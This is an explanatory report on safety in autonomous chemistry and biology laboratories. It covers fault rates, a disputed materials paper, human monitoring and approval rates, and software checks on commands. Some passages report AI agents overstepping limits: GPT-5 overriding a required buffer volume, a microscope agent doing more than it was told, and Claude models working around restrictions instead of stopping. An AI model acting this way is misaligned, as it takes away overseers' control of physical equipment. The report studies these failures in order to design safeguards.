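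In 2026 people set the direction of research and the limits on the experiments, improve the machines, refill supplies and respond to faults. Walters and colleagues chose their powders partly for safety and stability in air, and kept the furnaces between 200 and 1,100 °C. A violent reaction is therefore much less likely than at Texas Tech or T2, although the laboratory still has flammable ethanol and very hot furnaces.

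### When a rack jams

If a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out during the night, the line halts. A graduate student, who may be asleep, gets an e-mail and a Slack message. According to Sisson, the student can log in from bed, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

*AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the control software behind these alerts. Each notification explains the problem and lists possible responses, and the program continues according to the person's choice. The designers wanted people to be able to respond without knowing much about the laboratory. This is more guidance than the operator at T2 had, since his procedures did not cover a loss of cooling. But the software relies on the answer, so a sleepy student who reports that a rack is clear when it isn't could send the robot arm into it.

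Fei and colleagues also published fault rates for the laboratory's first year and a half:

| Task | Times run | Tasks with a fault | Tasks a fault ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing and mixing | 333 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Heating in a box furnace | 403 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Heating in a controlled gas | 27 | 22.2% | 7.4% |
| Recovering the powder | 2,818 | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| X-ray measurement | 2,658 | 4.7% | 1.2% |
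| Storage | 2,574 | 0.1% | 0.04% |

These percentages imply about 277 tasks with faults, or one every two days. About 84 of the faults, or one every six or seven days, ended the task. If faults at different steps were independent, a sample that used a box furnace had about a 14% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.988 × 0.950 × 0.958 × 0.953 × 0.999).

The software could often save a task after a fault in powder recovery or X-ray measurement by trying again or asking a person to help, but it rarely could after a fault in a box furnace. Fei and colleagues blamed the faults on worn-out hardware and communication errors that had not appeared in early testing, and expected the rate to fall as they wrote more recovery routines. The furnace faults matter most for safety, because a furnace stays hot after the robots stop.

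Other laboratories report similar causes. *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) reports that its system, ScatterLab, had problems with unresponsive pumps, Wi-Fi interruptions, bubbles and misaligned samples. Most errors paused the system until someone restarted it from the last successful step. Five people monitored it during a four-day run at an X-ray facility, which is a lot of supervision for a self-driving laboratory. In *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023), a system that mixed coloured liquids ran for at most 8 hours and 12 minutes without human help, or about one night.

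A person who answers the same alert every night may stop asking why it keeps coming, much as T2's owners got used to overheating. To guard against this, the software in *La Agente Óptima* stops and requires a person if the same fault occurs twice in a row, even if it had classed the fault as one it could handle alone. It recognises a repeat by error type and device, and ignores details such as the time, which would make every fault look new.

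### How quickly someone can fix a fault remotely

There seem to be no published figures for how long the A-Lab's students take to respond. The closest evidence comes from a study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people could repair staged faults by remote control. Six people with little experience steered a robot arm with a 3D mouse. They had to complete an interrupted vial transfer, replace a missing vial holder and pick up a dropped vial.

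When one knob controlled every movement, people completed the vial transfer in 71% of attempts. Moving two of the tilting motions to separate keys raised this to 86% and made repairs about 26 seconds faster on average across the three tasks.

In another experiment, eight people had to steer the arm around obstacles and line up two markers. Fewer than half succeeded in their first two attempts, but all did by the sixth. Before anyone showed them a route, successful attempts took 77 seconds on average.

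A repair can therefore be quick once a person has practised. But the participants were awake, sitting at the controls and aware of what they had to do. A student at home also has to notice the message, wake up, log in and work out what happened, and these steps probably account for most of the delay. The delay only wastes time when a rack jams, but it would be dangerous in an experiment that becomes unsafe before anyone can respond, as the reaction at T2 did.

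Remote repair has an important safety advantage. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes an analysis of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal. In most of the robot accidents, the robot moved unexpectedly while a worker was within its reach, and many of the accidents happened while people were troubleshooting. Students who fix the A-Lab remotely avoid this danger, but they still face it when they come in to free a jammed arm.

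### Faults that trigger no alert

The A-Lab's published fault rates include only the faults that its software detected. *Towards a Modular Architecture for Science Factories* (2023) gives the example of a misaligned robot that drops a sample but reports delivering it. No alert goes out, and the laboratory may then measure an empty holder. *AEGIS* (2026) warns that such a failure also corrupts later experiments, because the software learns from the false result.

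Spills can go unnoticed in the same way. According to *PREVENT* (2025), the navigation sensors on mobile laboratory robots do not detect small hazards such as vials, contaminated gloves or spilled liquid. Some handling errors are also fairly common. *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (Fakhruldeen, Nambiar and colleagues, 2025) reports tests at the University of Liverpool in which robots with extra sensors capped vials successfully 88% of the time. A badly capped vial could expose someone to a toxic chemical, so those sensors are important for safety even when the experiment can tolerate the error.

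*AI for Science in Space* recommends that an autonomous laboratory distinguish between a negative result, invalid evidence and an operational failure. If a robot drops the sample and the software records a yield of zero, it may wrongly classify the recipe as a failure. In the A-Lab's best-known mistakes, by contrast, the robots mostly worked as intended, but the software recorded successes that outside chemists did not accept.

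### The 2023 paper and its correction

In November 2023, the A-Lab's team reported in Nature that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets. The laboratory had worked day and night for 17 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Collaborative breakthrough AI research involving Assistant Professor Chris Bartel published in Nature*. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon challenged the results on X, and he and Leslie Schoop were among the chemists who reanalysed the data.

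*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the objections. The critics concluded that none of the 41 compounds was new. About two thirds were probably known materials in which atoms predicted to occupy separate sites were mixed together. Scientists had already reported most of the others.

The A-Lab's team replied in a correction that the press reported in January 2026, more than two years after the paper. *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) says that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The team may have meant that, but most readers of a paper with "novel materials" in its title would have understood something else. That phrase in the title is now "inorganic materials".

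The team also checked the X-ray patterns by hand and revised the count:

| Step | Successes | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 41 | 58 |
| Remove a compound included in the training data by mistake | 40 | 57 |
| Remove four whose X-ray patterns were inconclusive | 36 | 57 |

The success rate fell only from 71% to 63% despite the severe criticism, because the corrected count still includes partly mixed versions of a target and compounds that were already known. The 36 successes are reasonable evidence that the laboratory can make roughly what it sets out to make, but not that it discovered 36 materials.

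Checking whether a material is new takes more than a database search. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 predicted compounds, having screened out known ones mainly with databases. A more thorough literature search later showed that other scientists had already reported three of the compounds the team made. The team learned this before publication and disclosed it.

The A-Lab's team now seems to check more before publishing. In the 2026 study, human experts reviewed every identification the software made and redid the analysis by hand when they disagreed with the software. The robots failed to recover 26 of the 1,035 samples as powder, and the team excluded nine more because the X-ray analysis was poor.

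### How a mixed crystal can pass for an ordered one

A sample that Di Gianluca and colleagues made at the University of Florida, not at the A-Lab, shows how this kind of misidentification can happen, although they identified it correctly.

1. A database predicted a crystal of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium in which each metal has its own set of positions.
2. The researchers melted the three metals together, kept the sample at 1,000 °C for a week and measured its X-ray pattern.
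3. The main lines in the pattern come from the overall lattice, which is much the same whether or not the molybdenum and iridium are mixed. Software that tested only the predicted structure might have reported a success at this point.
4. If molybdenum and iridium kept to separate positions, there would be an extra line at an angle of 23.6°. The researchers looked for it and found nothing.
5. They concluded that the two metals were mixed at random across the same positions, so the predicted crystal had not formed.

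The line disappears because X-rays scattered from the two sets of positions partly cancel. What remains depends on the difference between the atoms in them. If a fraction *x* of the molybdenum and iridium atoms have swapped places, the brightness of the line is proportional to

(1 − 2*x*)²(*f*ᴵʳ − *f*ᴹᵒ)²,

where each *f* measures how strongly that element scatters X-rays. If a quarter of the atoms have swapped, the line has only a quarter of its full brightness. If half have swapped, it vanishes.

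By the same formula, this test fails when the two elements have nearly the same number of electrons. An iridium atom has 77 electrons and a molybdenum atom 42, so they scatter X-rays very differently. Iron has 26 and cobalt 27, so the extra line would be extremely faint even in a perfectly ordered crystal. Di Gianluca and colleagues could not tell whether iron and cobalt were mixed in two of their samples. In such cases, a good match between the pattern and the prediction means little, like a negative result from Dugway's weak anthrax test.

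A reviewer therefore has to compare how well the predicted structure and a mixed structure fit the measurement, and ask whether the measurement could distinguish the two. The A-Lab's newer software, *Dara* (2025), ranks several possible sets of compounds instead of producing a single answer. This makes the comparison easier only if those sets include the mixed structures.

### Studies of people who monitor machines

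Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with rare, difficult failures and too little practice. This fits the student on call fairly well. The novices at Livermore failed often at first and improved quickly, but a student who handles an unusual fault twice a year would get little practice. The argument fits the 2023 paper less well, because chemists with the necessary skills were available and some of them found the problems soon after publication.

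Leonel da Silva and colleagues also cite a more recent version from Mica Endsley, who argued in 2023 that people find an AI system harder to understand as it becomes more capable. This claim, too, comes without measurements from laboratories.

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth tested attention by having people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They detected noticeably fewer of the double steps after the first half hour. This finding is relevant to the five people monitoring ScatterLab, and perhaps to an expert checking hundreds of X-ray patterns in a row. It does not describe a sleeping student, who relies on the alert and isn't watching anything.

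Automation complacency, or checking an automated system less after coming to rely on it, is closer to what may have happened with the 2023 paper. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave volunteers a flight simulation with two manual tasks and an automated system that watched the engines. The volunteers noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who didn't have the manual tasks noticed nearly all the failures.

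Reviewers who see one correct identification after another, and have papers to write, are in a similar position to the volunteers with the constant system. But the volunteers had only moments to notice each failure, while the A-Lab's team had months to examine their data. It is also unclear how much anyone checked the patterns before publication, so complacency is only a plausible explanation.

Road accidents are a poorer comparison. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its backup driver was watching television on a phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue*. Investigators of this and similar crashes named overreliance on automation as one of the causes. A driver may have a second or two to react, but the A-Lab's line stops and waits. Pausing protects against inattention as long as the experiment is safe to pause and the software detects the fault.

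### Cameras that look for trouble

Cameras could catch some of the problems robots do not report. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such a system with recordings from a Liverpool laboratory that has three mobile robots. AI models answered questions about the images, such as whether a person was wearing a lab coat or lying on the floor. Separate infrared cameras measured the temperature at places where a fire might start.

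With the best-worded questions, the better model was right about lab coats in 97.5% of images and about a person's posture in 97%. It was right about posture only half the time when a single question listed several positions.

Even 97% accuracy would be too low for an alarm that runs all day. If the system checked one person every minute for eight hours and was wrong 3% of the time, it would raise about 14 false alarms a day (480 × 0.03). Real collapses are so rare that nearly every alarm would be false, and people would probably start to ignore them. The system could wait for several detections in a row, but a person who kneels to reach a low cupboard may look like an accident in every image.

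When someone isn't wearing a lab coat, the system immediately stops the robots and plays a spoken warning. If the person still isn't wearing one after ten minutes, it messages other staff. That delay is reasonable for a missing coat, but the whole emergency at T2 lasted ten minutes.

The models were much worse at deciding what to do. When the researchers simulated a fire and asked where the robots should go, one model gave a safe answer in only one of ten trials, even with a full list of possible positions. It did well when the researchers first removed the dangerous positions from the list. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues concluded that the system was promising for alerting people but not ready for full-scale use as a safety system.

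Other systems monitor the robots' work instead of the people. *AI for Science in Space* reports that one camera system judged 97.5% of 200 staged cases correctly, but this figure covers only error detection, not whether the robot then recovered. In *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an AI supervisor that diagnosed faults and suggested corrections raised robots' success rates by 4 to 16 percentage points. Those tests took place in a simulation, where errors such as dropped vials cause no real contamination.

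### Safety analysis and machinery law

Researchers in the field have begun to analyse these risks. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares self-driving laboratories with self-driving cars and other autonomous machines, and considers accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* recommends a risk assessment before the technology spreads further.

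*Safe-SDL* (2026) goes further, stating that self-driving laboratories have already had safety incidents. It traces them mainly to poorly defined operating limits, sensors that measured the wrong quantity, and poorly tested AI-written procedures. It gives no count of incidents or hours of operation, so it cannot show how dangerous the laboratories are. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) lends some support to the point about limits. It finds that the most frequent failures involve violated constraints, such as mixtures that clog a dispenser or settings outside an instrument's range.

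The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from January 20, 2027, sets rules for the remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines. The manufacturer must give the supervisor an accurate view of what the machine is doing and a warning when a dangerous situation requires intervention. The supervisor may remotely stop the machine, restart it, or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see the area where it works, either directly or through cameras. The machine must not run when the supervision system is off.

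These duties fall on the manufacturer, and they do not set a maximum response time or require the supervisor to be awake. They would not apply to the A-Lab, which is in California. Even in Europe, the regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and meant for temporary use in a laboratory. The regulation will probably matter most for European laboratories that buy standard mobile robots, which will come with the required cameras and warnings, though the laboratories will still have to decide who answers the warnings at night.

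## AI agents that run instruments: tests of the agents and of human approval

The A-Lab now uses an AI agent, a language model that plans and acts through tools, to interpret results and propose experiments. Other groups have described in more detail what their agents decide, and several have tested how agents behave when they control an instrument. Supervisors could review every step of a fixed list of reactions in advance, but they cannot do this with an agent because it can change its plan. They can instead approve its requests as they arrive, have software block some of them, or both.

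### GPT-5 in a protein laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a laboratory in Boston where the model GPT-5 designed experiments and robots ran them. The aim was to lower the cost of making protein without living cells, a method that mixes DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria, salts, sugars and other ingredients. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, attribute 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates to GPT-5's six rounds of design. The cheapest recipe made a test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698.

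| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the ingredients and amounts in each mixture | GPT-5 |
| Analysing results and suggesting new ingredients | GPT-5 |
| Checking that a design could run | Software |
| Writing the instructions for the instruments | People |
| Preparing, loading and unloading materials | People |
| Improving the stock solutions, DNA and cell extract | People |
| Monitoring the laboratory remotely | People |

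Before a run, the software checked that each plate had the right layout, controls and number of repeats, that the ingredients were available, and that their volumes were permitted. Some designs failed these checks, so GPT-5 was asked to produce twice as many as the team needed. Smith and colleagues do not describe a check for hazards, which seems reasonable because the reactions were only 20 microlitres, less than a drop, and made mostly from common biochemicals.

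Two of the 480 plates had badly flawed designs but passed the checks and ran. On one, GPT-5 had tried to override the required amount of a buffer solution to make room for other ingredients, and the wells ended up with more than 20 microlitres. On the other, a bug in GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, and every well contained only glucose and ribose. No protein formed.

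People discovered both mistakes after the runs. The error rate of 0.4% includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, and a subtler one might have looked like a poor recipe. A mistake in these runs ruined a plate, whereas a student at Texas Tech who confused units made 30 grams of explosive.

In the first three rounds, Smith and colleagues also had another language model act as a principal investigator, to criticise and score GPT-5's designs. They could not establish that the scores identified better experiments. Some of the best recipes came from high-scoring designs and others from low-scoring ones, and costs kept falling in rounds without scoring. This reviewer judged scientific merit, not safety, but the result is a good reason to measure what an extra reviewer contributes before relying on one.

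### From safety questions to real instruments

The simplest test of an agent is to ask it questions. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests whether models recognise laboratory hazards, and none of the models scored above 70% on identifying them. Newer models probably do better, but a good score may not mean that a model will act safely in a laboratory. *LABSHIELD* (2026), which evaluated 33 models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4, found that scores on general multiple-choice safety questions poorly predicted how safely a model performed in laboratory settings. Models that reasoned explicitly before answering were more accurate, and much depended on whether a model noticed the hazard.

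An earlier test on a real instrument found a similar gap between knowledge and practice. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, gave agents 100 tasks on a scanning probe microscope, the type of instrument that Liu automated at Oak Ridge. They ran each task three times with each of four models. The best, GPT-4o, made errors in 29% of its 300 trials, and the worst, GPT-3.5, in about 67%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the other models on questions about materials science but did worse than GPT-4o at the microscope. All four models are now several generations old, so these error rates are out of date.

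The kind of error may matter more than the rate. GPT-4o failed to follow instructions in 5.7% of trials, sometimes by doing more than it was asked. In one case, it was told only to change the cantilever, the small arm that carries the tip, but it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking" and point out that the final result was sometimes still correct. A supervisor who checked only results would have missed the error in those cases, just as the yield of Sangji's first reaction at UCLA did not show how she had handled the syringe.

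Mandal and colleagues responded by withholding the manual for the most delicate operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, and leaving those to trained people. This is weaker than blocking the commands, because an agent that remembers a command can issue it without the manual. The researchers suspect that sleepwalking agents act from memory instead of following their instructions.

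### Acting on what actually happened

Experiments often depart from the plan, and an agent then has to base its next step on the actual outcome. *Labference* (2026) tests whether three systems can do this in a simulated laboratory. A sample of unknown mass sits on a scale, and a robot has to bring the total to a target by adding one weight of 10, 20, 50 or 100 grams. If the scale reads 130 grams and the target is 180, the robot should add the 50 gram weight. Two of the systems are models trained to turn camera images directly into movements, and in the third a GPT model directs the robot.

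| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-driven control | 10 | 100% | 80% |

The first two systems picked the right weight no more often than chance. A robot that always picked the same weight would be right about a quarter of the time if each weight were needed equally often, and some runs showed a preference for one weight. Both robots could pick up a weight and put it on the scale, so a camera set up to detect dropped objects would not have caught the wrong choices.

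The GPT-driven system chose correctly in all ten trials, but it failed twice when poor grips let the weight slip. Ten trials are too few to establish that its choices are reliable, because a system that chooses correctly only 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making ten correct choices in a row.

It was also slow, taking about 30 minutes to compute each trial's 50 seconds of movement. The simulation paused while the model computed, but a real reaction would have continued. At T2 Laboratories, the reactor exploded about ten minutes after the operator called for help. The 30 minutes covered all the decisions in a trial, and *Labference* does not report how long each one took, but a system this slow should not be responsible for stopping a fast reaction.

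A test at the University of Toronto used a real instrument and Claude Opus 5, a much newer model than the one in the microscope study. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, the agent analysed 28 small reaction mixtures and controls to find which of six oxidants produced the most azo dye. People had prepared all the mixtures. The agent chose the order of the measurements, flagged two samples that had probably not transferred properly, and correctly identified the best oxidant. Three chemists agreed with its identification of the product. The agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results during a period of almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher.

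### Stopping at a limit or working around it

At Texas Tech, students decided for themselves when to ask. *HiL-Bench* gave reason to doubt that agents ask when they should, and the Toronto test adds some laboratory evidence. Software there refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One refusal came when the agent tried to run a sample before a researcher had given it permission to use the instrument. The agent then asked the researcher for that permission in the project's chat room.

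A supervisor would want this, although the agent asked only after the software had stopped it. The other 11 refusals are weaker evidence about escalation, because they concerned matters such as a full queue, a sample already waiting or another session using the instrument. The agent also had no other route to the instrument, so the test cannot show whether it would have asked if it had found a way around the block.

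Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and the company's own work. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The report covers cases where something had gone wrong, so it does not show how often Claude stops when it should, but it is good evidence that a capable model may treat a restriction as an obstacle to its task. Laboratories should therefore assume that an agent might use any route to an instrument that their software leaves open, such as an old password or a second control program.

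An agent can also ask for help and be wrong about the cause. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, had an agent dilute dyes twofold, eleven times in a row. Measurements showed that each step diluted most of the dyes only about 1.4- to 1.5-fold. The agent reported the discrepancy and suggested that the liquids had not mixed well enough. A person watching the video found that the robot was dispensing and drawing liquid at the very bottom of each well, where dense dye collected, and that some pipette tips were pressed against the well floor and partly blocked.

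The factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99 with the tips raised and a better mixing method. The agent's explanation was incomplete, but its report was still useful because it brought in someone who could look at the equipment. That person needed the video to find the fault, so a laboratory that wants its agents to escalate problems should also give people a way to investigate those problems.

### Who checks when several agents work together

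Laboratory systems often divide the work among several agents. In the microscope study, a planner passed tasks to one agent that ran the instrument and another that analysed the data. On ten of the tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 70% of the time with this arrangement and 58% of the time as a single agent.

But a team may check its work less carefully. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams often acted less safely, and much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or left them to others. Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

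Neither this study nor the work in Anthropic's report was done in a laboratory, so the size of the effect in laboratories is unknown. The same pattern appeared at UCLA, where Harran relied on Hurley to train Sangji, but Hurley did not think that was his job. A named safety lead also resembles the observer that Schreiber proposed at Los Alamos.

A safety lead should be somewhat independent of the agents it checks, because agents that run on the same model may all miss the same hazard. The lead also needs the power to stop an instrument, because otherwise it can only issue warnings, like Texas Tech's safety office before the explosion.

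### What an approval rate measures

Many designers rely on people to approve an agent's actions, but they don't agree on how often. *Safe-SDL* describes a system called Osprey that requires a person to approve each plan before any hardware moves. In Toronto, a researcher gave approval once, for the method, the permitted samples and the maximum number of measurements, and the agent then worked within those limits. Mandal and colleagues considered having people review risky actions but left this out because waiting for an answer would slow the experiments.

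If each approval took one minute, approving all 465 of the Toronto tool calls would take nearly eight hours. Approving only the 31 that ran a sample would take about half an hour in total, but someone would have to be available each time, including at night. Requiring approval only for actions with physical consequences is therefore much more realistic than requiring it for every action.

The best figures on how people supervise AI agents come from programming. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer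 users.

These users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be sensible for programmers, who can usually undo a change to a file, but a chemist cannot undo an addition to a flask. In the laboratory, stepping in helps only if the process is slow enough to stop in time.

It is tempting to read 93% as a sign that people approve requests without looking. But the rate depends on how many requests deserve refusal as well as on how carefully people review them. Suppose a share *q* of requests is bad, the reviewer catches a share *d* of the bad ones and wrongly refuses a share *f* of the good ones. The approval rate is then

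*A* = (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + *q*(1 − *d*).

A high approval rate is compatible with excellent or useless review. If 7% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer (*d* = 1, *f* = 0) approves 93%. A reviewer who refuses 7% of requests at random also approves 93%, but catches only 7% of the bad ones. If only 1% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and may look careless.

Safety depends on *d*. A laboratory can measure it by planting bad requests among the real ones, as long as software keeps the planted requests from reaching the instruments. Automatic checks can be tested in much the same way, with samples known to be bad. No self-driving laboratory seems to have published such a test of human approval.

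A small test would give only a rough estimate of the share of errors that reviewers catch. If they caught 14 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. The planted errors would also have to be rare and realistic, because reviewers who expect an error in every fifth request will check more carefully than they normally do.

The result would also depend on what the request shows the reviewer. A biologist would probably have refused a plate at once on seeing that it contained only glucose and ribose, but might have approved it if the request showed only that the plate had passed validation. Osprey's plans give a reviewer much more information, including the steps, the resources they need and a safety assessment with a stated level of confidence. But if an AI system writes the assessment, the reviewer is partly relying on the judgement they are supposed to check.

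### A change that bypassed approval

The clearest failure of approval in the Toronto test began with the researcher. About 20 minutes after approving a maximum of 20 measurements, the researcher asked the agent to measure every sample and raised the maximum to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the new number went into the campaign record without a second approval.

The change was harmless because it only meant running more samples through the same instrument, but it overrode a limit that the agent could not change. If the number had been a temperature or a quantity of reagent, the same override would have been the kind of unreviewed change that management of change is meant to prevent. An approval system needs a quick way to make legitimate changes, or people will bypass it.

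Even a limit that looks harmless, such as a maximum number of measurements, can affect what an agent does. The Toronto team later replayed the recorded data and gave the agent different limits. With a tight limit, it usually reached the best sample at about its seventh measurement. In a single run with a limit that allowed it to measure all 28 samples, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at its 21st measurement. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that a reviewer should not assume an agent will follow the same plan after its limit goes up.

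### Checking a command before it runs

Software can enforce limits without waiting for a person. *Safe-SDL* starts from what it calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap": a command can be correctly written, refer to real equipment and use permitted amounts, yet still be dangerous because of the state of the laboratory. For example, adding 10 millilitres of a catalyst may be safe if the flask is cold and the pump runs slowly, but not if the flask is hot and the catalyst goes in all at once.

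The software therefore has to check the state that a command would produce. Let *x* stand for everything the system tracks, such as temperatures, pressures and the contents of each vessel. Each operating limit is a function *c*ᵢ(*x*) that must not rise above zero. For a maximum of 150 °C, the function is *T* − 150. The system may run a command only if every *c*ᵢ(*x*) stays at or below zero, from the start of the operation to the end. In *Safe-SDL*, the check goes as follows:

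1. The agent submits a request, and the software records it.
2. The software reserves the equipment, so that no other program can use it, and reads the sensors.
3. It simulates the whole operation.
4. It compares the simulated states with the limits.
5. If they all pass, the machines carry out the command, and the software stops them if the readings depart too far from the prediction.
6. The software confirms that the result matches what it expected.

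The third step covers the whole operation because a reaction can start and finish at a safe temperature but overheat in between. In an example from *Safe-SDL*, an AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, and the software rejects the proposal. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes.

Delley and colleagues report a real rejection of this kind, though their experiment used dye and water. Their agent proposed lowering eight pipette tips into a trough together. The simulator rejected the move because the tips would span 72.0 mm and the trough was only 71.2 mm long. The agent then switched to seven tips. A person reading the command would probably not have noticed a difference of less than a millimetre.

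*Safe-SDL* also proposes a second check that works continuously during the run and changes a command as little as possible to keep it safe. For a temperature limit, a simple version is

d*T*/d*t* ≤ *γ*(*T*ₘₐₓ − *T*),

where *γ* sets how cautious the system is. If the maximum is 150 °C and *γ* is 0.1 per minute, the mixture may warm by 10 °C a minute at 50 °C, by 1 °C a minute at 140 °C and not at all at 150 °C. An agent that asks for faster heating gets only the permitted rate.

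Such a rule works only if the system can control the temperature. When the cooling failed at T2, no available command could have kept the heating within the rule's limits.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

This kind of check can enforce only the limits on its list. T2's owners could not have written a limit to prevent a second reaction they did not know about, and a simulation based on their knowledge would not have predicted it. Software would also have approved every filling of the tank in Hawaii, where the only limit was on pressure.

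The Toronto checks have the same gap by design. They control which samples the agent may run and how, but *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* states that they do not assess whether a proposed experiment is hazardous. The researchers suggest adding a chemical safety agent to assess hazards before a person approves the limits. Such an agent could catch known dangers that the researchers had overlooked, but it too would have to recognise the hazard.

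A check can also fail because the system has incorrect information about the current state of the experiment. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The instrument identified products by mass and could not distinguish the two, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, but every later safety check would have been based on the wrong chemical. The remedy was to add a second method of analysis that depends on molecular structure instead of mass.

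Operators often discover that a limit is missing only after something has gone wrong. After GPT-5 overrode the buffer volume, Smith and colleagues added a rule to prevent it from doing so again. Learning from mistakes this way is sensible when each one wastes a plate of protein, but not when the first could injure someone.

*Safe-SDL* suggests giving a system more freedom after a period without incidents, typically hundreds of successful operations, and automatically reducing that freedom after an incident. The automatic reduction is a good rule, but the standard for increasing freedom is weak for serious hazards, because a system with a 1% chance of an accident per operation would still complete 300 operations without an accident about 5% of the time. *Safe-SDL* also reports no measurements of how many dangerous commands its checks would stop or miss.

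Laboratories can reduce the danger from unknown hazards by having the software permit only actions that people have evaluated and approved, like the approved measurement methods in Toronto. A list of forbidden actions would still allow any dangerous action that nobody had thought of. However, self-driving laboratories exist to try new things, and a strict list of approved actions could prevent the most interesting experiments.

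A practical compromise is to allow unfamiliar mixtures only in very small amounts, behind a shield, until someone has evaluated them. Limiting the quantity reduces the energy that an unexpected reaction can release. It offers much less protection against highly toxic substances or living pathogens, which can cause serious harm in tiny amounts.
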